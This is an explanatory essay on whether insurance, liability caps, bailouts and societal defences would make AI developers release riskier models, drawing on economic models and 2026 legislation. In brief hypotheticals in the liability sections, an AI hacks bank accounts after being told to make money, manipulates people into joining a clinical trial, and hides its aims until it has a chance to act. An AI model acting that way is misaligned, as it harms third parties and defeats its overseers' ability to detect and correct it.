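# Would societal safety nets lead AI developers to release more dangerous models?

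## What a safety net is and how it enters a release decision

Each time an AI company finishes a new model, it has to decide whether to release it, to whom, and after how much testing. Criminals may use a released model to break into computer systems, or the model may act in ways its developer never intended. A safety net is an arrangement outside the developer that reduces, pays for or limits the cost of harm from a released model. For example, software makers can patch their products faster, insurers can cover losses, legislatures can limit what a developer owes in damages, and governments can stand ready to rescue a developer that would otherwise fail.

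Safety nets have clear benefits, but they may also weaken a developer's reason for holding back a dangerous model if that reason is partly fear of the consequences. This concern comes from economics, and people have also raised it about seat belts, insured bank deposits and the limited liability of nuclear power companies. Whether it applies to AI developers depends a good deal on the type of safety net.

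### Adaptation and the case for resilience

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. It contrasts adaptation with measures that change the capabilities themselves, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or restricting who may use it. The framework follows a chain from the use of a model, to a first harm, to the wider impact, and society can intervene before each stage. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write spear-phishing emails, which are tailored to trick a particular employee into giving up access. The target company can avoid the attack by making its staff's contact details hard to find. It can defend against emails that do arrive by training staff and flagging suspicious mail. If the criminal gets in, the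 company can still remedy some of the damage. For example, if it has planted false documents among the real ones, whoever buys the stolen files cannot rely on them. Remedies can also be financial. The paper lists compensation schemes among the responses to a cyberattack on infrastructure, and Bernardi's plainer account, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, adds insurance for victims.

Resilience is the capacity to keep adapting in this way, and its advocates begin by arguing that the alternatives are weak. Bernardi and colleagues point out that as training gets cheaper, more actors can build a given model. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Safeguards also fail, because users find ways round them, and anyone who holds a model's weights (the numbers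 that define it) can often remove them cheaply. Restrictions also block good uses along with bad ones. For example, a model without knowledge of virology is less useful to a medical researcher. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reach a similar conclusion. They argue that a model asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from phishing, so the main defences have to be downstream, in email filters, browsers and the screening of orders for biological materials. They add that policies which limit powerful AI to a few actors leave society exposed to a single failure, such as a leak of weights.

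None of this settles how developers would respond. The definition of adaptation holds the spread of AI capabilities fixed, whereas the worry is that developers will spread them further because society has adapted. Bernardi and colleagues mention this worry once, in an appendix on the possible adverse effects of their work, where they write that adaptation "should not give free reign to AI developers to make risky deployment decisions". They don't explain what would prevent that. Elsewhere they count more open release among the benefits of adaptation, since publishing model weights would be less risky in a better-defended society.

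Narayanan and Kapoor write that companies race to the bottom when they can push the costs of poor safety on to others, and that the race stops once regulation puts those costs back on the companies. But they do not apply this argument to resilience. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they recommend resilience partly because it "does not impose costs on AI companies". That is a fair selling point, but it also means that resilience gives developers no new reason to be careful, and may remove one they had.

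The forum post *Will AI Resilience Protect Developing Nations?* comes closer to the worry. It warns that resilience in the leading developers' home countries is no "blank cheque" for deploying their models, because the models also reach countries without comparable healthcare, technical staff or public institutions. The warning seems right for defences in particular, because each country has to build its own, while a release often reaches the whole world at once.

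### Four kinds of safety net

Defences, such as faster software patching, screening of orders for synthetic DNA and backup power for hospitals, reduce the harm itself. Defences in this broad sense include much of what Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance, as well as remedies that repair something instead of paying for it. A defence reduces what the developer might have to pay only by reducing the damage to everyone.

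Insurance moves the cost of a harm, but not the harm itself, to an insurer in return for a premium. Because the insurer would have to pay for the harm, it has a reason to keep the customer careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the insurer's tools for this, including deductibles, monitoring, refusal of cover and premiums that reflect the individual customer's risk.

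A liability cap limits the damages a firm has to pay, leaving victims or taxpayers to bear the rest. In Illinois, OpenAI backed a bill, SB 3444, that would limit when people can sue the developers of the most expensive models over catastrophes such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage (Quartz, 2026). The bill would protect only developers that had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. This is a conditional shield rather than a cap, but for a developer that meets the conditions it would work much like a cap of zero. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. In July 2026, the state's governor signed a different law, which requires large AI companies to write plans for reducing risk and to undergo yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs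 AI bill into law* (2026).

A government rescue uses public money to keep a firm in business after a loss it could not bear alone. The firm pays nothing for this protection, and economists call the carelessness it can cause "charity hazard". Expecting a rescue can be enough to affect a firm's decisions, even if no one has enacted one in advance. In November 2025, after remarks by OpenAI's finance chief raised the question of a federal bailout for AI companies, US officials said they had no plans for a financial backstop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

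### Moral hazard and risk compensation

Two mechanisms could make a developer bolder. Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else bears part of the loss. For example, a cyclist may stop using a second lock if an insurer will replace a stolen bicycle in full. Risk compensation means taking more risk because the activity has become safer. A driver whose new car has better brakes may go faster in the rain, even though the driver would still be the one hurt in a crash.

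Insurance, caps and rescues work through moral hazard, and defences mainly through risk compensation. The two may look the same from the outside, since both lead a company to release a model sooner than it otherwise would. But risk compensation starts with a real gain in safety, which the bolder behaviour may partly cancel, fully cancel or outweigh. Better brakes, for example, still save lives if drivers speed up only a little, but the roads can end up more dangerous than before if they speed up a lot.

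Economists distinguish how carefully someone does something (the care level) from how much of it they do (the activity level). Trout illustrates this with driving, where care is how cautiously one drives each mile and activity is the number of miles. For an AI developer, care would be the testing and safeguards that go into each release, and activity would be the number of releases and how widely the company makes each model available. A developer could test every model as thoroughly as before and still add to the total danger by releasing twice as many. Evidence that testing has not slackened would therefore not be enough to show that the total danger has not grown.

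### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a developer can release a model now or spend another six months making it safe. Releasing it now would earn the developer an extra $0.6bn but carry a 1% chance of a disaster that does $500bn of damage. Waiting would eliminate that risk. The developer has $100bn of assets and cares only about expected money, which is the sum of each possible gain or loss multiplied by its probability.

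With no safety net, a disaster would cost the developer everything it owns, which is $100bn. A 1% chance of that is an expected loss of $1bn, more than the $0.6bn it would gain by releasing early, so the developer waits. Waiting is also the right choice for society, whose expected loss from early release is $5bn. But the developer counts only a fifth of the damage, because it is judgment-proof, or unable to pay, for the rest.

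| Safety net | Developer's expected cost of early release | Developer's choice | Expected damage to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1bn | Waits | None |
| Liability cap of $15bn | $0.15bn | Releases | $5bn |
| Defences that cut the damage to $50bn | $0.5bn | Releases | $0.5bn |
| Defences that the developer believes cut it to $50bn, but that cut it only to $250bn | $0.5bn, as it believes | Releases | $2.5bn |
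| Full insurance at a flat premium | Nothing extra | Releases | $5bn |
| Full insurance at a risk-based premium | $1bn | Waits | None |

The cap changes the developer's decision without changing the danger. Any cap below $60bn would have the same effect, since 1% of $60bn is what the developer stands to earn. An expected rescue works the same way, because a developer that counts on the government to absorb all but $15bn of its loss will make the same calculation and release.

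If defences really cut the damage to $50bn, the developer can pay for all of it, so its calculation matches society's and release is worthwhile for both. In the $250bn case, the developer releases the model because of its false belief. Had it known the true figure, it would have waited, because $250bn is still more than it owns and its expected loss would still have been $1bn.

Even a developer with accurate beliefs may release a model that society would rather it delayed. Suppose the defences halve the chance of a disaster, to 0.5%, but leave its size at $500bn. The developer's expected loss falls to $0.5bn, so it releases the model, while society expects to lose $2.5bn. This can happen when the developer could never pay for a disaster in full, so it matters whether a defence makes disasters smaller or rarer.

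The effect of insurance on the release decision depends on how the premium is set. A flat premium is the same whether the developer releases now or later, so it doesn't affect the choice, and the developer considers only the $0.6bn it would gain by releasing early. An insurer that sets its premium by risk would charge about $1bn to cover the early release, which is 1% of the $100bn it might have to pay out. The developer would then pay with certainty what was its expected cost without insurance.

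With working defences, the developer releases a model that it would otherwise have kept back. The release carries a risk that waiting does not, but society still gains $0.1bn in expectation, so a riskier release doesn't prove that a safety net did more harm than good. The example also understates the benefits of release, since it counts only what the developer earns. If users gained more than $4.4bn beyond what they paid, even the release under the cap would be worth the risk for society as a whole, though the people who suffered the damage might reasonably disagree.

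### The argument in five premises

The claim that safety nets would backfire can now take a more exact form:

1. Developers hold back or delay some dangerous models because they fear losses.
2. The safety net lowers the loss they expect.
3. They respond with riskier releases.
4. Nobody else restores the restraint they have dropped.
5. The added danger exceeds the protection that the safety net provides.

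The first four premises imply that developers would release more dangerous models. Concluding that society would have been better off without the net also requires the fifth. The first conclusion doesn't establish the second, though people can easily treat it as if it did. With the defences that cut damage to $50bn, for example, the first four premises hold but the fifth fails.

The $15bn cap satisfies all five premises. It meets the fifth almost automatically, because a cap alone gives the public no protection to weigh against the danger. A risk-based premium makes the second premise false, or the fourth if we say that the insurer restores the fear that the cover removed. Regulators might also restore that fear, as might the auditors introduced by the new Illinois law, provided that they can stop or delay a release.

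The fifth premise is harder to establish for defences than the example suggests, because the example includes only one developer. Better patching protects hospitals and power grids against models from every developer, including careless ones, and against human attackers who use no AI. Kapoor and Narayanan make the same point about biological threats, where screening helps whatever the source of the danger. The added risk from one company's bolder releases would have to outweigh all of that protection. However, competition may push several developers to grow bolder at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that firms which invest heavily in reducing risk can lose ground to faster rivals. A developer in that position has good reason to use any new margin of safety to move faster.

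There is reason to doubt the first premise, that fear of the consequences makes developers cautious. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several US senators, who assume something like it, want civil and criminal liability for the misuse of advanced models because it would give their makers more incentive to prevent harm. But the same *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less reason to invest in preventing harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. If a developer already expects to pay for little of the damage, a safety net would do little to make it less cautious.

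## What AI developers stand to lose without a safety net

A developer whose model contributes to a disaster could have to pay damages, and could lose customers and the goodwill of a public that may not distinguish it from its competitors. Governments might restrict its business, and the people who run it could be among the victims. A safety net reduces only some of these losses. Liability insurance, for example, pays damages but doesn't bring customers back. How much a safety net could reduce developers' caution therefore depends on which losses they fear now, and how strongly.

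### What victims can sue for

In the United States, most claims over harm from AI would come under tort law, the mostly state-level law that lets injured people sue for compensation. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone already has a duty to take reasonable care, so a developer may have to pay if its negligence leads to injury or property damage. The paper describes three cases in which a developer would plausibly be liable. In the first, researchers test a new model by asking it to write a computer worm, which escapes and spreads to millions of machines. In the second, a user tells a released model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a company releases a model without decent safeguards, and a criminal uses it to write a worm.

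Victims would find it hardest to win a lawsuit against an AI developer when a criminal used the model to harm them. Courts usually excuse a defendant that could not have foreseen that someone else would misuse its product. AI developers have warned about misuse so often that they would struggle to call it unforeseeable, but some courts have shielded gun makers from liability even for misuse the makers could foresee. Victims also have to trace the harm to a particular model. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

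The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that negligence law requires too little of developers. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court would ask whether a developer had done the standard tests, but probably not whether it should have released the model at all. If someone then got round the safeguards and used the model to run a huge scam, Weil thinks the developer would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Negligence law therefore gives developers a reason to take the industry's usual precautions, but little reason to limit what they release.

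Strict liability would give them that reason, because it makes a company pay for the harm it causes no matter how careful the company was. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts are reluctant to add new activities to the list. Many states also have stricter rules for defective products. In 2024 it was unclear whether these rules covered AI, since the few courts that had considered the question mostly did not count software as a product.

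### When a company cannot pay

Even a victim who wins in court can collect only what the company has. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that a company that can't pay in full for the harm it causes will take too little care and do too much of the dangerous activity.

The developer in the worked example waited because it had $100bn to lose. With only $40bn, it would expect to lose $0.4bn, less than it could earn by releasing early, so it would release. Insolvency therefore limits this developer's liability to $40bn even without a legal cap. A legal cap of $50bn would not make it any less careful, since it already ignores damage above $40bn.

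Trout mentions a complication raised by the economist Randolph Beard. If a company is likely to go bankrupt after an accident, some of the money it spends on precautions would otherwise have gone to the victims. Precautions therefore cost the company less than they appear to, and in theory it could even take too much care. But this effect shrinks as accidents become rarer, so it would hardly matter for an AI catastrophe.

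Two studies of hazardous industries suggest that the judgment-proof problem is real. One of them, *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins, 1990), examined whether companies organize themselves so that victims have little to collect. By the 1970s, US companies increasingly had to pay for diseases that appeared years after workers were exposed to dangerous substances. Companies could avoid paying by leaving the dangerous work to a small separate corporation with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins compared more and less hazardous industries between 1967 and 1980, and estimated that the wish to escape liability had increased the number of small corporations in the US economy by about 20%. This evidence is indirect, because they counted companies, not accidents, and hazardous industries may have changed in other ways over the same years.

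Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) comes closer to measuring how much care firms take. Oil and gas producers in Texas are supposed to plug their old wells and prevent leaks, but a small producer could go bankrupt and leave the state with the bill. In the early 2000s, Texas began to require all producers to post a bond or a similar guarantee, so that money would be available even if they failed. About 6% of producers left the market immediately. They were mostly small and tended to have worse environmental records than those that stayed. Among the remaining firms, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 5% on average, while the largest 20%, which produced most of the oil, kept producing as before. Environmental outcomes, including those related to groundwater pollution, improved sharply.

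The argument about safety nets assumes that companies respond to the losses they expect, and both studies support this. Firms in Texas became more careful when the state made them bear more of their losses. A safety net would make developers bear less of theirs, so it seems reasonable to expect them to become less careful, but neither study tested this. The Texas results also suggest that the effect depends heavily on whether a firm can pay. The big producers could already afford to clean up their wells, so the new rule gave them no reason to change.

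### How much AI developers could pay

Trout asked whether AI developers could pay damages of $20bn, which is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so they could pay. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to judge. Investors valued OpenAI at $300bn in March 2025, but it had lost about $5bn the year before, and its assets were mostly software and skilled staff, which victims can't easily turn into money. OpenAI might have been able to raise $20bn from investors after a disaster, or they might have pulled out.

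Trout concludes that judgment-proofness is not the main problem with the largest developers' incentives. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, and so has an interest in showing that developers need insurance. But this finding weakens the best-known argument for requiring insurance, and it reverses Trout's earlier position, so I think the conclusion reflects the figures rather than that interest.

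However, $20bn is a limit on what insurers can cover, and a disaster could cost far more. Weil considers an AI system that kills a million people. Even if courts awarded only $1m per death, the damages would be $1tn, more than the net assets of any of the companies above. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider an enormous bill unfair. The largest developers therefore have reason to fear lawsuits over a $20bn cyberattack, and a cap or an insurance policy could reduce that fear. But every developer is judgment-proof for harm of around $1tn, and a safety net that paid only for losses beyond a developer's assets would not change how careful it is.

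Weil proposes getting around this limit by making developers pay for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a clinical trial manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer serious side effects. The harm is small enough for the company to pay for, but it shows that the system is willing to deceive people, which could have led to something much worse. Weil would have courts add punitive damages for that larger risk. Whether this would deter a catastrophe depends on how many near misses come before it. If courts could collect at most $20bn each time, a thousand near misses per catastrophe would let them charge for a disaster of $20tn. With only ten, they could charge for $200bn, a fifth of the damages in the case of a million deaths. Weil also points out that an AI system that hid its aims until it had a good opportunity might cause no near misses.

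### Customers, reputation and the race

Trout asks readers to imagine that OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash in case of an accident. Trout's gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who run the companies, would not act very differently. This is only an intuition, but it is a reason to look beyond the courts.

Losing customers is a penalty for some failures. A chatbot that invents facts is less useful to businesses, so a developer that fixes the problem will gain customers. But many potential victims of AI are not customers. If criminals use a model to attack a hospital, the hospital's patients can't punish the developer by switching to another model. Customers also can't easily tell which developer is better at preventing a disaster that has never happened. In a survey that Trout cites, about 70% of machine learning researchers said that safety research should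 have a higher priority. Fewer said "much" higher when the examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions. Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. This is weak evidence, since the survey measured researchers' opinions rather than company spending.

A disaster could also damage the whole industry's reputation and bring harsh regulation, as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did. This gives developers as a group a strong reason to be careful, but each one has a weaker incentive. If five equally large developers shared the loss, each would have reason to count only a fifth of it when deciding how much to spend on preventing its own accidents. Insurance against lawsuits would leave this incentive mostly intact, but defences could weaken it, because fewer or smaller disasters would also mean less public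 anger.

Developers also fear falling behind, which works against caution. Trout draws here on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric. In Shavell's analysis, a company can lose only what it owns today, but a bankrupt company also loses its future profits. If accidents are the main threat to a company's survival, it may therefore take more care than would be best for society. If poor profits are the main threat, it will take even less care than the judgment-proof problem predicts, because spending on safety brings bankruptcy closer. Real companies seem to fit this pattern to some extent. Trout cites studies that found less safe products or more workplace injuries at firms with low profit margins.

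Trout thinks many AI startups are in the second position, since they lose money and depend on investors who expect rapid growth. These startups face a more pressing danger from rivals than from a rare catastrophe, so a safety net would reduce their caution less. But a profitable developer with good prospects has a lot to lose from an accident that would bankrupt it. A liability cap or a government rescue would remove its fear of such an accident by letting it survive.

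### Developers' own fear of catastrophe

AI developers may also fear what AI could do to them. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026, partly because people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Leaders of some of the largest AI companies then called for slower development, and AI-related shares fell around the world. Insurance and liability caps cannot reduce a fear of dying, but effective defences could. If this fear holds developers back, such defences might make them bolder, even if nobody expects to be sued. But the fall in share prices suggests that investors see slower development as a loss, so an executive who acts on this fear may have to disappoint them.

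*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) shows why a developer's fear for itself is not enough to prevent dangerous releases. In the paper's model, a single developer chooses how novel to make an AI system, and the more novel it is, the less anyone knows about its side effects. The developer can release the system to everyone immediately or first test it on a few users, which reveals the side effects but delays most of the income. The side effects hurt the developer as much as everyone else, and at first no law makes it pay for the harm to others.

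The developer therefore compares all of its income with only its own share of the harm. Suppose there are 999 households and one developer. It would be best for society to test the system first whenever the expected harm to all 1,000 exceeds the system's value to its users. The developer will test only if the expected harm to itself exceeds that value, so the total harm has to be 1,000 times larger before it tests. Even if a test shows that the system is harmful, the developer will keep selling it unless its own share of the harm exceeds that value.

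A developer that has to pay for all the harm it causes makes the same choices society would, but this stops being true if its liability is limited to its revenue. The limit makes no difference once a test has revealed the harm, because a developer that would owe all its revenue has nothing to gain from selling. Before the test, the limit makes release a more attractive gamble, because the developer keeps its profits if the side effects are mild, and loses only its revenue and suffers its own share of the harm if they are terrible. It therefore tests too rarely and builds systems that are too novel. Guerreiro and colleagues find that mandatory testing, combined with limited liability, comes close to the best outcome if testing is cheap.

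Testing works better in the model than it would in reality, because a test reveals everything and the developer can withdraw the system afterwards. A real trial with a few ordinary users may not show what a criminal could do with an AI system, and a developer can't take back weights that it has published. But the point about timing probably still holds. A limit on liability does most of its damage while developers are still uncertain how dangerous a system is, because that is when they decide how much testing to do.

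### Proposals to make developers pay more

Several proposals from 2026 would give developers more to lose. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) presents a model bill, dated July, that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. These include events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500 or do $1bn of property damage. The Illinois bill that OpenAI backed has similar thresholds but would protect developers from such claims. Under the institute's bill, a developer that published a model's weights would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those involving modified versions. The bill covers only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so some dangerous models could escape it as training becomes more efficient.

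A second model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would settle whether AI models count as products. In any state that adopted it, developers would be manufacturers, and a court deciding whether a model was defective would consider how well they had tested it before release. The bill also covers any company that controls a developer through day-to-day management, but exempts passive investors. This would make it harder for a large company to avoid liability by working through a small one, as Ringleb and Wiggins found that firms in hazardous industries did. Victims could also claim the full amount from any one of the companies responsible, so the bankruptcy of one would matter less, although neither bill could make companies pay more than they have.

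Criminal penalties could deter developers more if they applied to managers personally, because the threat of prison doesn't depend on a company's assets. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the Republican senator Josh Hawley promoted an upcoming bill to make companies liable for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). By the next day, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced legislation, Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The legislation would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking under both criminal and civil law.

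A week later, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The market protects third parties less than any other victims, so the act would add a penalty where developers now have little to fear. The proposal was still a draft, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

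A separate Senate draft relies less on fear of losses. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care" to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could also block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. This power would restrain a developer that had no money to lose, or one that a safety net had made careless. But the draft would also override state AI laws, which might include any based on the Future of Life Institute's bills. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, told them that the committee could not take up a bill until after the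 November election.

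## Defences that reduce the harm a model can do

A developer may take more risk if it sees that society has better defences. How much more depends on what it would gain from a more powerful system and how much it was holding back. The economist Philip Trammell built a simple model of this choice, using human extinction caused by AI as the example.

### A model with one developer

People outside the company move first and do some amount of safety work, S. The developer sees this and chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI system is and how widely it releases it. The system then either kills everyone or turns out to be safe, and

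chance of survival = exp(−C/S)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.72, raised to the power x. If the developer releases nothing dangerous (C = 0), survival is certain. The chance falls as C grows, but more slowly when S is large.

If everyone survives, the outcome is worth C + k to the developer. Extinction is worth zero, and k is the value of life without the system. A positive k means that the developer would rather have no AI than an AI that kills everyone. Trammell measures capability by its value to the developer, so each extra unit of C adds exactly one unit of value. The developer therefore chooses C to maximize

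exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

Each small increase in C raises the value of surviving at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of surviving at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer keeps increasing C until the two rates are equal, which happens when C + k = S. Its best choice is therefore C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k. Putting this back into the first formula gives, for S above k,

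chance of survival = exp(−(1 − k/S))

If k is positive, the chance of survival falls as S grows. The table shows what happens when k = 1.

| Safety work by others (S) | Capability the developer chooses (C) | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if C cannot exceed 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 88% |

Suppose outsiders double their safety work from 2 to 4. If the developer keeps C at 1, the chance of survival is 78% and survival is worth 2 to the developer, for an expected value of 1.56. Raising C to 3 cuts the chance to 47% but makes survival worth 4, so the expected value rises to 1.89. The developer therefore raises C, and extinction becomes more likely than it was before outsiders did the extra work.

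Trammell explains this by comparing the developer to a shopper who pays for capability with some of its chance of survival. Doubling S halves the price, because the developer can now have twice the capability at the same risk. If k is zero, the developer chooses exactly twice as much capability, and its chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does. If k is 1, the developer already has something worth keeping, so it starts out more cautious and raises capability proportionally more when S doubles. C + 1 doubles from 2 to 4, so C triples from 1 to 3. Only a developer with a negative k, which would rather die than live without AI, less than doubles C, so its survival becomes more likely.

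The result doesn't depend on the exponential formula. For example, if the chance of survival were 1 − C²/S, a developer with k = 0 would also cancel the whole benefit of extra safety work, and its chance of survival would stay at two thirds.

The result depends heavily on whether the developer has room to increase C. In the last column of the table, C cannot go above 1, so once the developer reaches that limit, all further safety work goes towards survival. Flying seems to have followed this pattern. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes did, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes than do now. The first safety improvements led to more deaths because they made flying common. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because pilots and passengers had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

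Trammell uses heroin as an example of something far from its limit. It kills fewer people than alcohol does, probably because its dangers put most people off. If it became exactly as safe as alcohol, it would probably become more popular and eventually kill more people than alcohol does now.

An AI developer's limit is how capable a model it would build, and how widely it would release it, if safety were no concern. There is a limit because training and running larger systems costs money. If a company already releases its best chatbot as widely as it can afford, it is close to its limit, and better defences would mostly make people safer. But they might persuade a company far below its limit to release a system with huge potential benefits that it had held back for fear of a catastrophe.

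### From safety work to societal defences

Trammell meant S to stand for work that makes AI systems themselves safer, but it could also stand for defences such as backup power for hospitals. The model's order of moves fits these defences reasonably well, because a developer can often see which defences exist before it decides on a release, but other parts of the model fit less well.

In the model, a disaster always kills everyone, but many defences make disasters smaller. Suppose that S is 2 and k is 1, and that a new defence would let the developer keep half the value of its life without AI even after a disaster. The developer then has only 0.5 to lose, so it raises C from 1 to 1.5, and the chance of a disaster rises from 39% to 53%. But each disaster does half as much damage, so the expected loss from disasters, compared with life without AI, falls from 0.39 to 0.26. The extra risk the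 developer takes cancels only part of the defence's benefit.

The model also leaves out the developer's own safety work. A real company could respond to better defences by testing less, as well as by releasing more powerful systems. Economists call this crowding out, and it could happen at every layer of protection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends "defence-in-depth", which combines measures inside and outside AI companies, just as vaccines, masks and hand-washing together reduce infections. This works well if each layer stays as strong as before. If a developer relies on hospitals and software makers to catch what it misses, while they rely on the developer, the layers together give less protection than they seem to.

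The worst mismatch is that Trammell's developer suffers the whole catastrophe itself. In the model, when outsiders double their safety work, the value of the developer's gamble rises from 1.21 to 1.89. The developer is better off, and so is anyone else who values AI and survival as it does, even though they are more likely to die. The developer's choice is a mistake only for people with different values. For example, if someone valued life without AI at 10 instead of 1, the gamble's value to them would fall from 6.7 to 6.1.

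Most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people outside the company. A developer that would lose nothing in a disaster would already have no reason to hold back, so no defence could lead it to release more dangerous models. But a developer that bears some of the harm may hold a model back until a defence makes release worthwhile for it, even if the risk is still not worth it for everyone else.

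### The dangerous valley

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. Even a selfish developer won't release a badly aligned system, because a catastrophe would hurt the developer too. If a system is very well aligned, the developer releases it and society is mostly safe. Systems in the valley between are safe enough for their release to benefit the developer, but too dangerous for it to benefit society.

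The same valley exists for defences. In the earlier example of a developer choosing between early and late release, it covers chances of disaster between 0.12% and 0.6%. A defence that reduces the chance from 1% to 0.5% therefore puts the developer in the valley, while one that reduces it to 0.1% takes the developer past it. This makes weak or half-finished defences the most likely to backfire. Guest and colleagues recommend hardening society against misuse to address a different problem, but they don't discuss whether hardening could push developers into the valley.

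They point out that the valley affects everyone with influence over a release, including regulators and members of the public who put pressure on companies. A defence could make these people less cautious too, leaving nobody to make up for the developer's lost caution. Guest and colleagues suggest licences that would let a government block releases that are too risky for society. A regulator could then keep a developer out of the valley, provided that it judged the remaining danger for itself and was not simply reassured by the same defence.

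### What competition adds

A developer with rivals is more likely to use up any new margin of safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race between two states to deploy a powerful new technology. In each round, a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest chance of a disaster. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by less, and the amount depends on how hostile the two states are.

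In one example, one state starts out ahead, hostility is fairly low and the penalty for losing is 0.3. If the most powerful version causes a disaster less than about 17% of the time, both states always deploy it. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind holds back. Above 20%, the leader holds back too, and both settle for the weaker version if the state that is behind catches up. Suppose researchers cut the risk from just above 17% to just below it. Each deployment is slightly safer, but the state that was behind starts taking part, and the race becomes more likely to end in disaster. This happens even though Stafford and colleagues assume that the two states settle on the safest stable pattern of behaviour.

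Surprisingly, extra safety is more likely to help when rivals are hostile. If the harm from losing is 0.6, both states will deploy the most powerful version even when it is quite dangerous. Because they have little caution left to give up, making the technology safer reduces the total risk over a wider range of cases. The same logic applies in Trammell's model, where safety work helps most when the developer is already at its limit.

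How much caution rivals give up also depends on how close they are in capability. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states that each divide their effort between safety and performance. The winner deploys the technology, and the winner's level of safety is the chance of avoiding a disaster. In the most extreme case, the slightest lead in performance guarantees victory, and each state knows how capable the other is. The leading state's level of safety is its lead in capability divided by the level of hostility, up to a maximum of 1. With hostility at 0.9, a leader that is 0.45 ahead accepts a 50% chance of disaster, while a leader that is only 0.09 ahead accepts a 90% chance.

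Races are usually less dangerous when luck matters more, since cutting corners is then less likely to decide who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues see this in the early history of the atomic bomb. Around 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the US government had a much clearer idea of how to build a bomb and spent heavily to build one quickly. It held the first test in 1945, although some of the physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The example fits the theory, but the United States was also at war by 1942, which alone would explain the hurry.

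Neither model includes societal defences or companies. AI companies can share a market, so second place may be worth far more to them than in an arms race. But if they believe that a small lead will decide the outcome, they have a similar reason to respond to better defences by releasing models faster.

Defences could also slow a race between developers. A careful developer may be hurrying because it fears what a careless rival would do with a powerful system. Better defences against every developer's systems would make losing to that rival less frightening. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, making defeat less bad for the loser never increases the risk of disaster, and often reduces it. But defences would not reassure a developer that wants to be first for the money, so whether they speed up or slow down a race would depend partly on why the developers are racing.

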